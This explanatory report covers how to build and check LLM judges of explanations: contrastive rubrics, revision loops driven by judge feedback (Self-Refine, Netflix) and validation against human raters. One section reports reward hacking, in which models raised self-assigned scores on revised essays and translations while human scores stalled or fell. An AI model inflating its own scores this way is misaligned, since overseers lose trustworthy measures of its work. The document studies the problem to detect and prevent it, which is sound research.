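> "We refused your application because your net assets of $130,000 are above the $100,000 limit and because you own a house you could live in."
>
> "We have carefully considered your application. Unfortunately, your net family assets exceed the permitted limit of $100,000, which applies to every family without exception."

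If a developer asks a model what makes a good explanation of a refusal, it may well answer that a good explanation "is clear and complete". A lenient judge could pass both texts on that criterion, because the second is clear and sounds complete. If the developer asks why the first text is better than the second, the model has to look for differences, and it could find several:

| Possible criterion | First text | Second text | Use on other refusals |
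| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is clear and complete | Pass | Probably pass | Too vague to separate good from bad |
| Mentions the house | Pass | Fail | Works only for families who own a home |
| Names every rule that barred the family | Pass | Fail | Works for any refusal |
| States the value of the family's assets | Pass | Fail | Separates these two texts by accident |

The third criterion is the useful one. It doesn't give away the answer, so the judging is still reference-free, and a judge with the rules and the application can check it. But this pair doesn't show that the third criterion is better than the fourth. The developer would need more pairs to find out, including some in which the worse explanation also states the value of the assets.

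### Descriptions and examples together

The idea began as a way to improve the answers that models write. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, took questions from a cooking forum and from Reddit, where users vote on the answers. They showed a model the highest-voted and lowest-voted answers to one question and asked it to write a top-rated answer to another. In a second version, the model first described how the preferred answer differed from the other, then wrote its new answer using only that description. In a third, it used both the description and the examples.

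Using both the contrasting examples and a written description worked best in most cases. For ChatGPT on the Reddit questions, the average score from a GPT-4 judge was 0.583 with two good examples, 0.640 with the description, 0.654 with the contrasting pair and 0.690 with both the description and the pair. Gao and Das suggest that a description applies more widely but can be vague, while examples supply the detail. The judge had also seen good and bad examples, so it may have favoured answers written with the same kind of help.

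Bad answers the model wrote itself worked about as well as the low-voted human ones, and sometimes better. Reddit users downvote rude replies, but ChatGPT is rarely rude, so a rude example doesn't correct any fault it has. The same probably applies to judging. If a system's usual fault is leaving out a second reason, the bad explanations in the pairs should have that fault.

### Discarding criteria that fail

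Later researchers applied the idea to judging, using *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same request and a record of which one is preferred. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write criteria for each pair in three steps. The model extracts the explicit requirements of the request as "hard rules", lists the specific differences between the two answers, and turns each difference into a general principle. The prompt forbids criteria that mention particular facts or names, so it would rule out a criterion like "mentions the house".

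Liu and colleagues then had a model judge the same pair again using only those criteria, and discarded the criteria if it picked the wrong answer. They used the remaining criteria to train one small model to write criteria from the request alone and another to apply them. Together, these models reached an average accuracy of 70.1% on eight sets of chatbot answers, compared with 57.7% when the same base model wrote and applied its own criteria without training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrast, because the training also changed the judge.

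In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most requests in such collections had at least seven criteria, and that deleting a few hardly affected accuracy. Their method first profiles each of the two answers separately, with quotations as evidence, and then writes a few criteria that explain the differences between the profiles. In one example, a user wants an executive summary of a company. Without criteria, the judge preferred a long, neatly formatted answer that broke off mid-sentence. With the method's criterion that the summary must not be cut off, the judge chose the short, complete answer.

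Liu and colleagues kept the judge, Qwen3-8B, unchanged and varied only the criteria. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.4% without criteria, 79.0% with criteria written in one step and 85.8% with criteria based on the profiles. However, the model that writes these criteria sees both answers, even for new pairs, so it could choose an answer first and then write criteria that justify the choice.

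Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, measured how often a judge picks the right answer for the wrong reasons. They used pairs on which human raters had agreed, and a large model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference reasons for each preference. Every judge listed the differences between the answers before choosing:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Reference reasons found | Correct verdict without the right reasons |
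| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted only | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| Trained on worked examples | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for correct verdicts | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for correct verdicts with the right reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only correct verdicts barely improved accuracy and made the reasons much worse. The filter in the two earlier methods may have a similar problem, since it also checks only the verdict. Suppose 60 of 100 sets of criteria are useful and reproduce a known preference 90% of the time, while the other 40 are useless and reproduce it half the time by luck. The filter would keep 54 useful sets and 20 useless ones, so 27% of the remaining sets would be useless. Requiring each set to get three separate pairs right would leave about 44 useful sets and 5 useless ones, reducing the useless share to about 10%.

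### How good are criteria that a model writes unaided?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers that are hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long as the better one. People wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Seven models were about 26 percentage points more accurate with these criteria than with criteria they had written themselves.

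One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria reward an answer that asks for the rate. The model's own criteria reward correct arithmetic, so the judge chose an answer that had assumed 3%. The model could do the arithmetic, but its criteria left out the most important requirement, which was to ask for the missing rate. Sampling more criteria or revising them repeatedly didn't close the gap between the model's criteria and the human-written ones.

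Self-written criteria can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it wrote criteria from the request alone. When it first saw eight sample answers, without being told which were good, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. Sample answers improved the criteria in all four combinations of judge and benchmark, but the improved criteria beat judging without criteria only for GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

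### Support Vector Rubrics

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models write poor criteria because they describe good answers in general, when they should look for what separates two close ones. They named their method after support vector machines, which sort items into two classes by drawing a boundary that depends on the cases nearest to it. The method builds one bank of criteria for all requests:

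1. A model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares the two answers in each preference pair and proposes two to six specific criteria that the preferred answer meets better. A program merges near-duplicates and stores the rest in the bank.
2. For each criterion, the judge passes or fails both answers and picks the better one. The result, z, ranges from −1.25 to 1.25. Passing where the other answer fails counts for 1, and being better counts for 0.25.
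3. A small network reads the request and gives each criterion a relevance, α, which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has an overall weight, w, that is the same for every request.
4. A program adjusts α and w so that the preferred answers win by a clear margin.
5. Pairs that the method still gets wrong, or only just gets right, become *support pairs*. The model writes more answers to these requests that look plausible but are worse, and proposes new criteria from the comparisons. The program removes criteria that rarely help, and the process runs for three rounds.

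The margin for a pair is

margin = sum of α × w × z

and a positive margin means that the first answer wins. Suppose the bank has two criteria that are relevant to housing refusals. "Names every rule that barred the family" has α = 0.6 and w = 2, and "is polite" has α = 0.4 and w = 0.5. The better explanation above passes the first criterion where the other fails, so z is 1.25. Both are polite, but the worse one is more so, which makes z −0.25. The margin is 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.45, a clear win.

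In another pair, both explanations might name every rule while the worse one gives the wrong asset limit. Neither criterion covers this mistake, so the margin could be close to zero or negative. This would be a support pair, and comparing its two explanations could lead to a new criterion that all figures must match the rules and the application.

For a new request, the method picks six criteria from the bank before the judge sees any answer, so it can't choose them to suit an answer it already favours. Sun and colleagues took 36,591 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. They trained the method on 95% of these pairs, kept the rest to check its progress, and tested it on RubricBench. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B each time:

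| Criteria | Pairs judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge | 59.0% |
| Chosen from the learned bank | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |

The bank also helped four judge models that were not used to build it. They averaged about 80% with the bank, compared with about 58% without criteria.

The difference between 82.8% and 83.1% is too small to matter with 1,147 pairs. But the two sets of criteria led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each set was right on about half of those. For example, when a user wanted a self-introduction polished, the learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions, while the human criteria favoured the answer that had rewritten the text. At least one of the two sets gave the right verdict on 96% of the pairs, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

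### How much of the gain comes from contrast?

Sun and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Pairs judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 82.8% |
| No artificial bad answers | 79.0% |
| New criteria from all pairs, not only hard ones | 77.6% |
| Criteria that describe a good answer | 73.5% |
| Equal weights for the six chosen criteria | 64.3% |

The fourth row is the most direct evidence that contrast helps. Asking what makes a good answer, rather than what separates two answers, lowered the score by 9.3 points. This drop is larger than chance in the choice of test pairs would normally produce, although each version has only one reported result.

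Contrast still accounts for less than half of the improvement. Descriptive criteria with learned selection and weights scored 73.5%, 14.5 points more than the judge's own criteria. The weights mattered most, and a single criterion from the bank scored 81.5%, almost as much as six did. Knowing which criterion should decide a case therefore seems more useful than having a long list.

The human criteria also show that good criteria don't require contrast, since people wrote them without seeing the answers. They could work out from the request what the user needed. Comparing answers may help a model mainly because it is worse than people at working this out.

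RubricBench may also exaggerate the benefit, because the worse answer looks better in so many of its pairs. On three broader benchmarks, the same judge averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria, 87.0% without criteria, and 78.5% with its own criteria. The learned criteria helped with precise instructions but lowered accuracy on safety.

The learned criteria may partly work by countering a preference for long, elaborate answers. About a quarter of the pairs in the RubricBench test involve code, but the bank's criteria for code made up only 32 of about 45,700 selections. More general criteria, such as sticking to what the user requested, must have decided most of those pairs. A program that always chose the shorter answer would be a useful comparison.

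The training data may have given the method another advantage, because RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test, but similar requests and raters with similar tastes could remain. When trained on chatbot preferences, the method might do much worse on explanations of credit decisions.

### Criteria inherit the preferences behind them

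If people preferred the longer or neater answer in the training pairs, a model asked to explain their choice may turn length or neatness into a criterion. This seems to have happened with code, where 118 of the bank's 159 criteria concern format, such as whether the answer puts the code in a marked block. Sun and colleagues found that tidy but broken code could beat working code that looks worse. Many of the preferences behind *OpenRubrics* came from other models, which may add their own biases.

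Starting from human criteria could avoid some of this. For questions about health and research, *RubricRAG* (2026) shows a model human-written criteria for similar questions. The paper reports that this brought the model's own criteria closer to human ones than ordinary examples did, but similar wording doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

A judge can also revise its criteria without recorded preferences. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of answers to questions about images in both orders and update its instructions only when its verdict changed with the order. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8% on one benchmark and from 74.7% to 80.8% on another, at about four times the cost. But this method can't correct a bias that produces the same verdict in both orders, such as a constant preference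 for the more polite refusal.

### Testing derived criteria on explanations

In all of these studies, judges scored answers to requests, mostly from chatbots, rather than explanations of decisions or predictions. The nearest evidence is Arunkumar V's housing study, in which a sharper question made GPT-6 Luna far better at spotting useless explanations. Arunkumar V wrote that question, so the result shows that a good criterion helps, but not that a model can find one by comparing examples.

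A test would need pairs of explanations of the same decision, with a trustworthy record of which is better. Researchers would derive criteria from the pairs for some decisions and apply them to the pairs for others, using the same judge throughout. They would compare the derived criteria with a general instruction to reward clear and complete explanations, with criteria from an expert, and with the original pairs in the prompt. Giving the judge both the criteria and the pairs is also worth testing, since that combination worked best for Gao and Das.

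The judge should also pass or fail each explanation on its own. The learned bank still reached 79.7% on RubricBench when GPT-OSS-120B assessed the answers separately, but this doesn't show how many bad answers the model would pass.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the method. If raters simply pick the explanation they find more convincing, the derived criteria will reward plausibility. For housing refusals, raters can check the rules to see which explanation is more complete. For a model's account of its own answer, the evidence would have to come from experiments on the model.

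Small edits to an explanation could show whether the judge applies a criterion for the right reason. Researchers could delete only the sentence about the house, or add only a polite sentence with no information. If the judge scores completeness properly, the deletion should lower its score and the addition should not change it.

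## Does revising explanations on a judge's feedback improve them?

A judge can send a bad explanation back to its writer with a reason for the rejection. Suppose the first draft for the housing refusal names only the family's assets. The judge fails it because it leaves out the house, the writer adds the house, and the second draft passes. The loop works like this:

1. A model, the writer, drafts an explanation.
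2. The judge passes or fails the draft and gives a reason.
3. If the draft passes, the program keeps it and stops.
4. If the draft fails, the program adds the judge's reason to the writer's prompt, and the writer revises.
5. The new draft goes back to step 2. After a fixed number of retries, the program drops the explanation.

### Why a rising pass rate can mislead

Each retry gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a writer drafts 1,000 explanations, 700 of them good and 300 bad. The judge passes 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. Its feedback is useless, so every revision is exactly as good or bad as the draft before it. If the judge's mistakes on successive drafts are independent, these are the results:

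| | First drafts | After up to three retries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good explanations passed | 630 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Bad explanations passed | 60 of 300 | 177 of 300 |
| Pass rate | 69% | 88% |
| Share of passed explanations that are bad | 9% | 20% |

The pass rate rises by 19 points although no explanation has improved, and readers now see a larger share of bad explanations. A real judge may always miss or always catch a given flaw, which would make the effect smaller. Measuring the effect requires people, or a program that checks the explanations independently, because the judge's own scores can't show how large it is.

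### Self-Refine and Cross-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea with a method that needs no training. A single model writes a first draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, using a separate prompt for each step. It repeats the feedback and revision until it meets a stopping condition. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model's feedback is that its first reply contains no information about the game.

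*Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to explanations, but a second model, the critic, gives the feedback. The critic decides whether the explanation needs work, comments on it and suggests its own. The first model, the writer, then revises once. One question was where you would borrow coffee if you had none. The writer chose a convenience store, the critic pointed out that it had misunderstood borrowing, and the writer corrected both its answer and its explanation. Changing the answer is helpful in a quiz, but if the answer is a decision that somebody has already made, a revision that changes it no longer explains that decision.

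People rated the revised explanations for ten commonsense questions and ten health questions, with two raters for each explanation. These are the average scores for coherence, from 1 to 5:

| Writer | Source of feedback | Commonsense | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | Self-Refine | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2-7B | Cross-Refine, same model as critic | 4.40 | 3.20 |
| Qwen2-7B | Cross-Refine, two other critics | 3.80 and 3.65 | 3.85 and 4.20 |
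| Llama3-70B | Self-Refine | 2.80 | 4.35 |
| Llama3-70B | Cross-Refine, same model as critic | 4.05 | 4.55 |
| Llama3-70B | Cross-Refine, two other critics | 4.19 and 4.50 | 3.45 and 3.15 |

Every version of Cross-Refine beat Self-Refine on the commonsense questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that it did so on the health questions only when the same model wrote and criticised the explanations, perhaps because general-purpose models know too little medicine to help each other. Llama3's scores fit this conclusion, but Qwen2's coherence scores show the opposite. Neither pattern is reliable, because there were only ten questions and agreement between raters was low (alpha = 0.39).

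The raters scored only revised explanations, so the results don't show whether either method improved on the first draft. The writer may also have relied heavily on the critic's suggestion. In 22 of 27 combinations of models and data sets, the final explanation was closer in meaning to the suggestion than to the writer's own draft. If the writer is mostly copying, a developer could ask the critic to write the explanation instead.

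### The loop at Netflix

Netflix's recommendation system uses this loop on a large scale. Kong and colleagues began with about 900 messages that people had marked as pass or fail, with a written reason for each failure. Experts wrote some messages to contain known faults, a model wrote others to be borderline, and the rest came from the system itself. About 54% failed, far more than in normal use, because the team needed many bad messages to tune and test its judges.

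Three judges each check one criterion that a message must meet. Netflix keeps the criteria confidential. Each judge starts with the human raters' guidelines as its rubric. Another model reads the judge's errors and rewrites the rubric, and the cycle repeats. An error can be a wrong verdict or a correct "fail" for the wrong reason. The reason matters because the writer uses it to revise the message. If a judge fails the housing explanation for being impolite, the writer will probably add an apology without mentioning the house.

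To find wrong reasons, a *meta-judge* compares the judge's reasons with the human raters' reasons. On 300 pairs, it agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time about whether the two reasons matched. Kong and colleagues point out that this is a much easier task than judging the messages. All 300 pairs came from messages that both the judge and people had marked as failing, so the figure doesn't show how many bad messages the judge catches. It is also raw agreement, which can be high even for a meta-judge that always answers "match" if most of the pairs do match.

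Kong and colleagues compared this tuning with a version that used the wrong verdicts without the reasons, over eight random splits of the data. Including the reasons helped the judges reject more bad messages on two of the three criteria, though on one of them they also rejected more good messages. On the third, the original rubric already scored close to the maximum. The comparison shows that reasons are useful for tuning a judge, but it doesn't test whether better reasons lead to better revisions.

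In use, the system retries a message up to three times before dropping it, and more than 75% of messages pass. On a sample of 1,000 messages with four different writers, the pass rate rose with every retry but soon levelled off. The three strong writers achieved at least 80% of their possible gain within three or four retries. Fewer than half of the weakest writer's messages passed, even after twelve retries. Kong and colleagues conclude that feedback helps a capable writer but can't substitute for a writer's ability.

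The judges themselves measured all these pass rates, so some of the gain may come from repeated chances to pass, as in the invented example. Pass rates would level off even if the feedback were useless, so the levelling off is not evidence against this. Letting the writers try again without seeing the judge's reasons would show how much the reasons contribute.

Netflix also ran a five-week live test with tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations shifted their viewing towards titles they had not watched before by 0.2% compared with members who saw none, and they had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Both differences were statistically significant. They suggest that the messages are useful, but they don't show whether revision helped, because the test had no third group that saw only unrevised messages.

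Each week, the team already collects labels from at least three people on each of about 300 messages, including some that passed on the first attempt, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped. Comparing the first two groups would show whether bad messages get through more often after retries. Kong and colleagues report only that the judges' agreement with the majority verdict stayed within the permitted range, which is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

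This standard is easier to meet when raters disagree. Suppose three raters catch 95%, 85% and 75% of the bad messages. Their standard deviation is 10 points, so a judge that catches only 65% would be acceptable. The weekly reviews also helped because people noticed problems that the scores didn't reflect. Some messages compared stand-up shows that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every criterion but were confusing.

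### When the judge's scores rise and people's don't

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure, as when a revision raises a judge's score but doesn't improve the text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays five times. The same model wrote and judged the revisions, using the same rubric for both. Three people scored each version without seeing any other version of the same essay.

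The scores GPT-3.5 gave its own revisions rose and stayed high, while the scores people gave them fell in the final version. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its own revisions, but the scores people gave them rose in the later versions.

A copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay in isolation gave scores close to people's, so the model could judge these essays fairly well, and something about the shared conversation inflated its scores. The gap between the judge's scores and people's was clear when the writer and the judge received the same number of earlier versions. It was not statistically significant when they received different numbers, but 23 essays per condition could easily be too few to detect a moderate gap. These models are old, but having the judge read every draft in a new conversation is an easy precaution.

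*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 increasingly overrated its own translations as it revised them. GPT-4 translated sentences from Yoruba into English, scored each translation from −25 to 0, revised it, and kept the revision only if the score rose. One person also scored 50 examples from the start and end of the process. GPT-4's scores were on average 8.1 points higher than the person's at the start and 14.6 points higher after ten rounds. The person's scores showed no measurable improvement in quality, although an automatic measure showed that the translations had become more fluent.

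One source sentence described mice that had been diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two revisions, the rats were "non-diabetic" but had still developed diabetes. GPT-4 gave this version a perfect score, while the human rater gave it −11, the same score as the first translation.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's preference for its own text, but some of it probably comes from the rule for keeping revisions. If marks contain random errors, keeping the version with the highest mark will tend to select one that the model has overrated. Another of their experiments shows this effect without any revision. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.75 points, but when it chose from 32 translations, it overrated the one it rated highest by 20.9 points.

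GPT-4 improved its translations when a separate model, which had the correct translation, marked the position, type and severity of each error without giving the correction. GPT-4 could evidently fix mistakes that it had not detected by itself.

### Feedback that is worse than none

Inaccurate feedback can make a text worse than the first draft. Kumar and colleagues tested this on tasks where a program could check the final answer. In the largest test, a model wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a format, and then revised each response once. Some feedback came from a judge that saw only the response, and some from the same judge when it also saw the instruction. As controls, the model received either only a request to revise or an accurate list of the requirements it had failed.

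They repeated the test with factual questions and school mathematics. For the factual questions, the first judge saw the question but not the source. For the mathematics, it saw only the solution. These are the shares of requirements met and of correct answers:

| | Instructions | Factual questions | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the task material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
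| Feedback from a judge with the task material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, feedback from the judge that lacked the task material lowered the share of requirements met by 14 points, while simply asking the writer to revise raised it by 3. The writer fixed about as many failed requirements with the feedback (90) as without it (98). But with the feedback, it also broke 331 requirements that it had already met, compared with 56 without it. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the writer broke the other 146 while changing something else.

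The overall effect of a revision depends on how many requirements the first draft already meets:

change = share failed × share of those fixed − share met × share of those broken

With the harmful feedback, the writer fixed about 34% of the failed requirements and broke about 24% of the others:

0.16 × 0.34 − 0.84 × 0.24 ≈ −0.15

The writer was more likely to fix a given failed requirement than to break one it had met, but the responses still got worse because the first drafts met five times as many requirements as they failed. Feedback therefore has to be more accurate to improve better first drafts.

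Each further round of revision on the judge's feedback made the responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three. Telling the writer to act only on the judge's most serious criticism reduced the harm by about 60%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a more realistic case than withholding the whole instruction from the judge. They gave the judge the user's request but not the requirements on length, format and wording, as happens when a developer puts such requirements in hidden instructions that the judge never receives. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

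A judge needs the task material to give useful feedback, but having it isn't enough. The results in the table come from a Gemini judge. Its feedback on the instructions worked only slightly better than simply asking for a revision, even when it saw the instruction. On the mathematics, its feedback lowered the score slightly even when it saw the problem. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same material, raised all three scores, by 7 points on the instructions, 16 on the factual questions and 6 on the mathematics.

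The bare request to revise did the most damage in mathematics, where the writer made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a writer can reread an instruction to see what it missed, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so it changes something that was right. They didn't test this. If they are right, asking for a revision is safer for the housing explanation, which the writer can compare with the rules, than for a model's account of its own reasoning.

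### Checking narratives against the SHAP weights

In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) used a feedback loop to revise explanations like the earlier credit narrative. They had a model extract each input's rank, direction and value from the narrative and a program compare these with the SHAP table, instead of asking a judge for an overall opinion. If the narrative ranked the loan amount second and the table ranked it first, the writer was told of a rank error.

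The test used 100 narratives about predictions such as credit risk, diabetes and whether a student would pass an exam, each covering the four most important inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, the number of narratives with an error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. For Claude, feedback that identified the input and the kind of error was enough. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with exact instructions for the correction, which left 5 faulty narratives instead of 14. When He and Martens allowed nine revisions, most models stopped improving after about two.

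Feedback on style undid most of this progress. When He and Martens added a critic that looked for awkward transitions and illogical passages, Claude's narratives still contained errors in 28 cases out of 100. The critic sometimes suggested grouping related inputs, which disturbed their order of importance. It could also suggest reversing an effect that seemed implausible. In the student data, for example, lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, and a critic relying on common sense would flag that as a mistake.

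Extra revisions may account for some of the harm attributed to the style critic. Without the critic, the loop stopped as soon as a narrative matched the table, but with it, every narrative went through the same number of revisions. The writer therefore had more chances to introduce errors into narratives that were already correct.

The fall from 30 errors to 3 also depends on the checker that gave the feedback. He and Martens read the narratives in which the checker still reported errors and found that some were arguably correct, but they didn't check the other narratives for errors it had missed. Claude also began to use phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", which made the ranks easier to extract. No readers took part, so we don't know whether they would find this clearer or clumsy. The starting narratives were the worst of four sets, so the gain would usually be smaller.

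### Refining a model's account of its own answer

Models' explanations of their own answers have no reference explanations to be checked against, so Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested faithfulness by changing the question. They inserted a word, such as an adjective before a noun, and kept the cases in which the model's answer changed. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted word because it changed the answer.

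Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters explained their answers and then revised the explanations three times, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Explanations that left out the inserted word |
| --- | --- |
| None (first draft) | 54.8% |
| The model's own written critique | 47.6% |
| Five important words, chosen by the model | 37.2% |
| Five important words, according to the model's attention weights | 36.0% |

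Attention weights are numbers inside the model that set how much it draws on each word, but they are an imperfect guide to what influenced the answer. Most of the improvement came in the first round of revision.

The written critique, the feedback closest to ordinary judging, helped least. But the test may overstate the benefit of the word lists. It checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, and a list of five words from a short question will often include it. Revised explanations were also longer, which makes any word more likely to appear. An explanation can mention a word without describing how it affected the answer, so the true gain in faithfulness is probably smaller than the table shows. Giving the models five random words would help measure how much smaller.

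In a related experiment from *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), models edited a text just enough to change a classifier's prediction. The same classifier checked every attempt, so no failure could pass as a success. On news articles, the small model OLMo2-7B succeeded 74.2% of the time when it could retry without feedback, 79.4% with randomly chosen words as feedback and 80.2% with the words that SHAP rated most important. On one version of a logic task, random words beat every other kind of feedback. Much of the benefit seems to have come from retrying with a reliable check.

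It was also important to stop at the first success, because further revision sometimes turned a valid example back into an invalid one. In a user study, three people gave the finished examples an average of 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with less than 3 for two methods that make a single attempt. The study covered only ten items, and the participants did not rate the new method's early drafts.

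### Where revision is likely to help

A loop can be expected to improve an explanation if the check finds real errors, rarely invents them, and leaves correct text alone. How easy that is depends on the kind of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | A suitable check | What the check can't settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision under written rules | Compare every rule with the case and the explanation | Whether a layperson understands it |
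| Narrative of SHAP weights | Compare ranks, directions and values with the table | Whether the weights describe the classifier correctly |
| Program failure | Make the suggested change and run the tests | Whether the whole causal account is right |
| Recommendation message | Compare the facts with data about the titles | Whether the message is appealing |
| A model's account of its own answer | Change the input and see whether the answer and explanation change together | Most of what happened inside the model |

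The judge should report specific errors with evidence from the source, because a writer given only a general complaint may change things at random. The writer should correct those errors and leave the rest of the text alone. Since corrections can cause new errors, the program should rerun all the checks after each revision. Two or three retries are usually enough. If an explanation still fails, the program can reasonably drop it for a film recommendation, but a family refused housing needs an explanation, so a person should write it.

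Testing whether a judge's feedback improves explanations requires three versions of each one: the first draft, a revision after a bare request to revise, and a revision after the judge's feedback. Raters who don't know which version they are reading would check each one against the source, counting corrected errors and new errors separately. The comparison should include explanations that the system dropped during revision, since a system can raise its average quality by refusing to explain the hard cases. None of the studies above made this comparison on explanations with human raters.

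## How can a judge be checked before its scores are used?

A developer can check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the explanations it will have to mark. Good results on chatbot answers don't show that a judge will notice a missing reason in a housing refusal. Here is a procedure for the refusals:

1. Collect explanations that the system has written, including plenty of bad ones, ideally about 200. If bad ones are rare, add some with planted omissions, but report the results on those separately, since planted faults may be easier to spot.
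2. Set aside a random sample as well, to estimate what share of all the system's explanations is good.
3. Have at least three people mark each explanation on each criterion, with the rules and the application in front of them. They should not see the judge's verdicts or each other's.
4. Measure how well the people agree. If they often disagree about whether an explanation names every rule that barred the family, the instructions probably need rewriting.
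5. Split the labelled explanations in two. Take the prompt's exemplars from one part and use it to adjust the wording, and keep the other part for the final test. All explanations of the same refusal should go in the same part, or an exemplar could give away the answer to a test item.
6. Run the judge on the test part. Report sensitivity and specificity for each criterion with margins of error, and count the outputs that contain no readable verdict.
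7. Repeat the test when the judge, its prompt or the writer changes.

Some problems with a judge can be found without human labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score written feedback for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing, duplicated and constant scores, then compared the judges with each other. This revealed feedback that broke off early, and warnings of false statements that only one judge raised. But judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong, so the researchers plan to finish by having experts grade the feedback without ever seeing the judges' scores. They have not done this yet, so they can't say which judge is accurate.

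Developers can see what to repair in a judge when they check its results on each criterion separately. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists of ten points. Its overall error rate was 4.7%, but it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few points might remove many of the errors.

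These figures cover 180 answers. The judge's output was unreadable for another 30, all to the same three questions. Two questions dropped out of the results entirely, so unreadable outputs need to be counted.

### Why repeatable scores can be wrong

Scoring the same explanation several times is an easy test, but it measures only the random noise in a judge's scores. A judge that gives every refusal a 4 would pass this test, even though its scores are useless for telling good refusals from bad ones.

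Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured repeatability and agreement with people on the same texts. A very small model, GPT-2, wrote 300 answers to questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judges small enough to run on a local computer scored each one three times:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
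| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from people's scores | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

People's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement can't explain the low correlations between the judges' scores and people's. The two judges' scores correlated more with each other (0.531) than with people's. In mathematics, LLaMA's scores were almost unrelated to people's, with a correlation of 0.026.

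Stronger judges would probably agree more closely with people, and GPT-2's answers are far worse than those of any current system. But repeating the scoring would not have revealed the problem with either judge.

Statistics that need no human labels can also seem to measure accuracy when they don't. Zhu calculated a common reliability coefficient, KR-20, which rises when answers that satisfy one checklist point tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. When Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

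### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Human labels are also a less reliable check when more than one answer is defensible. Suppose a rater thinks an explanation could reasonably be judged either brief enough or too long, but the form requires a "yes" or "no". If people tend to pick "yes" in such cases and the judge tends to pick "no", they will appear to disagree even though both would accept either answer.

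Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how much it matters when more than one answer is reasonable, using 11 rating tasks and nine models. When they chose a judge by its agreement with raters who had to pick one answer, it performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen by their own method. They propose letting raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers fit. The developer then keeps the share of raters who accept each answer instead of reducing the ratings to one correct label.

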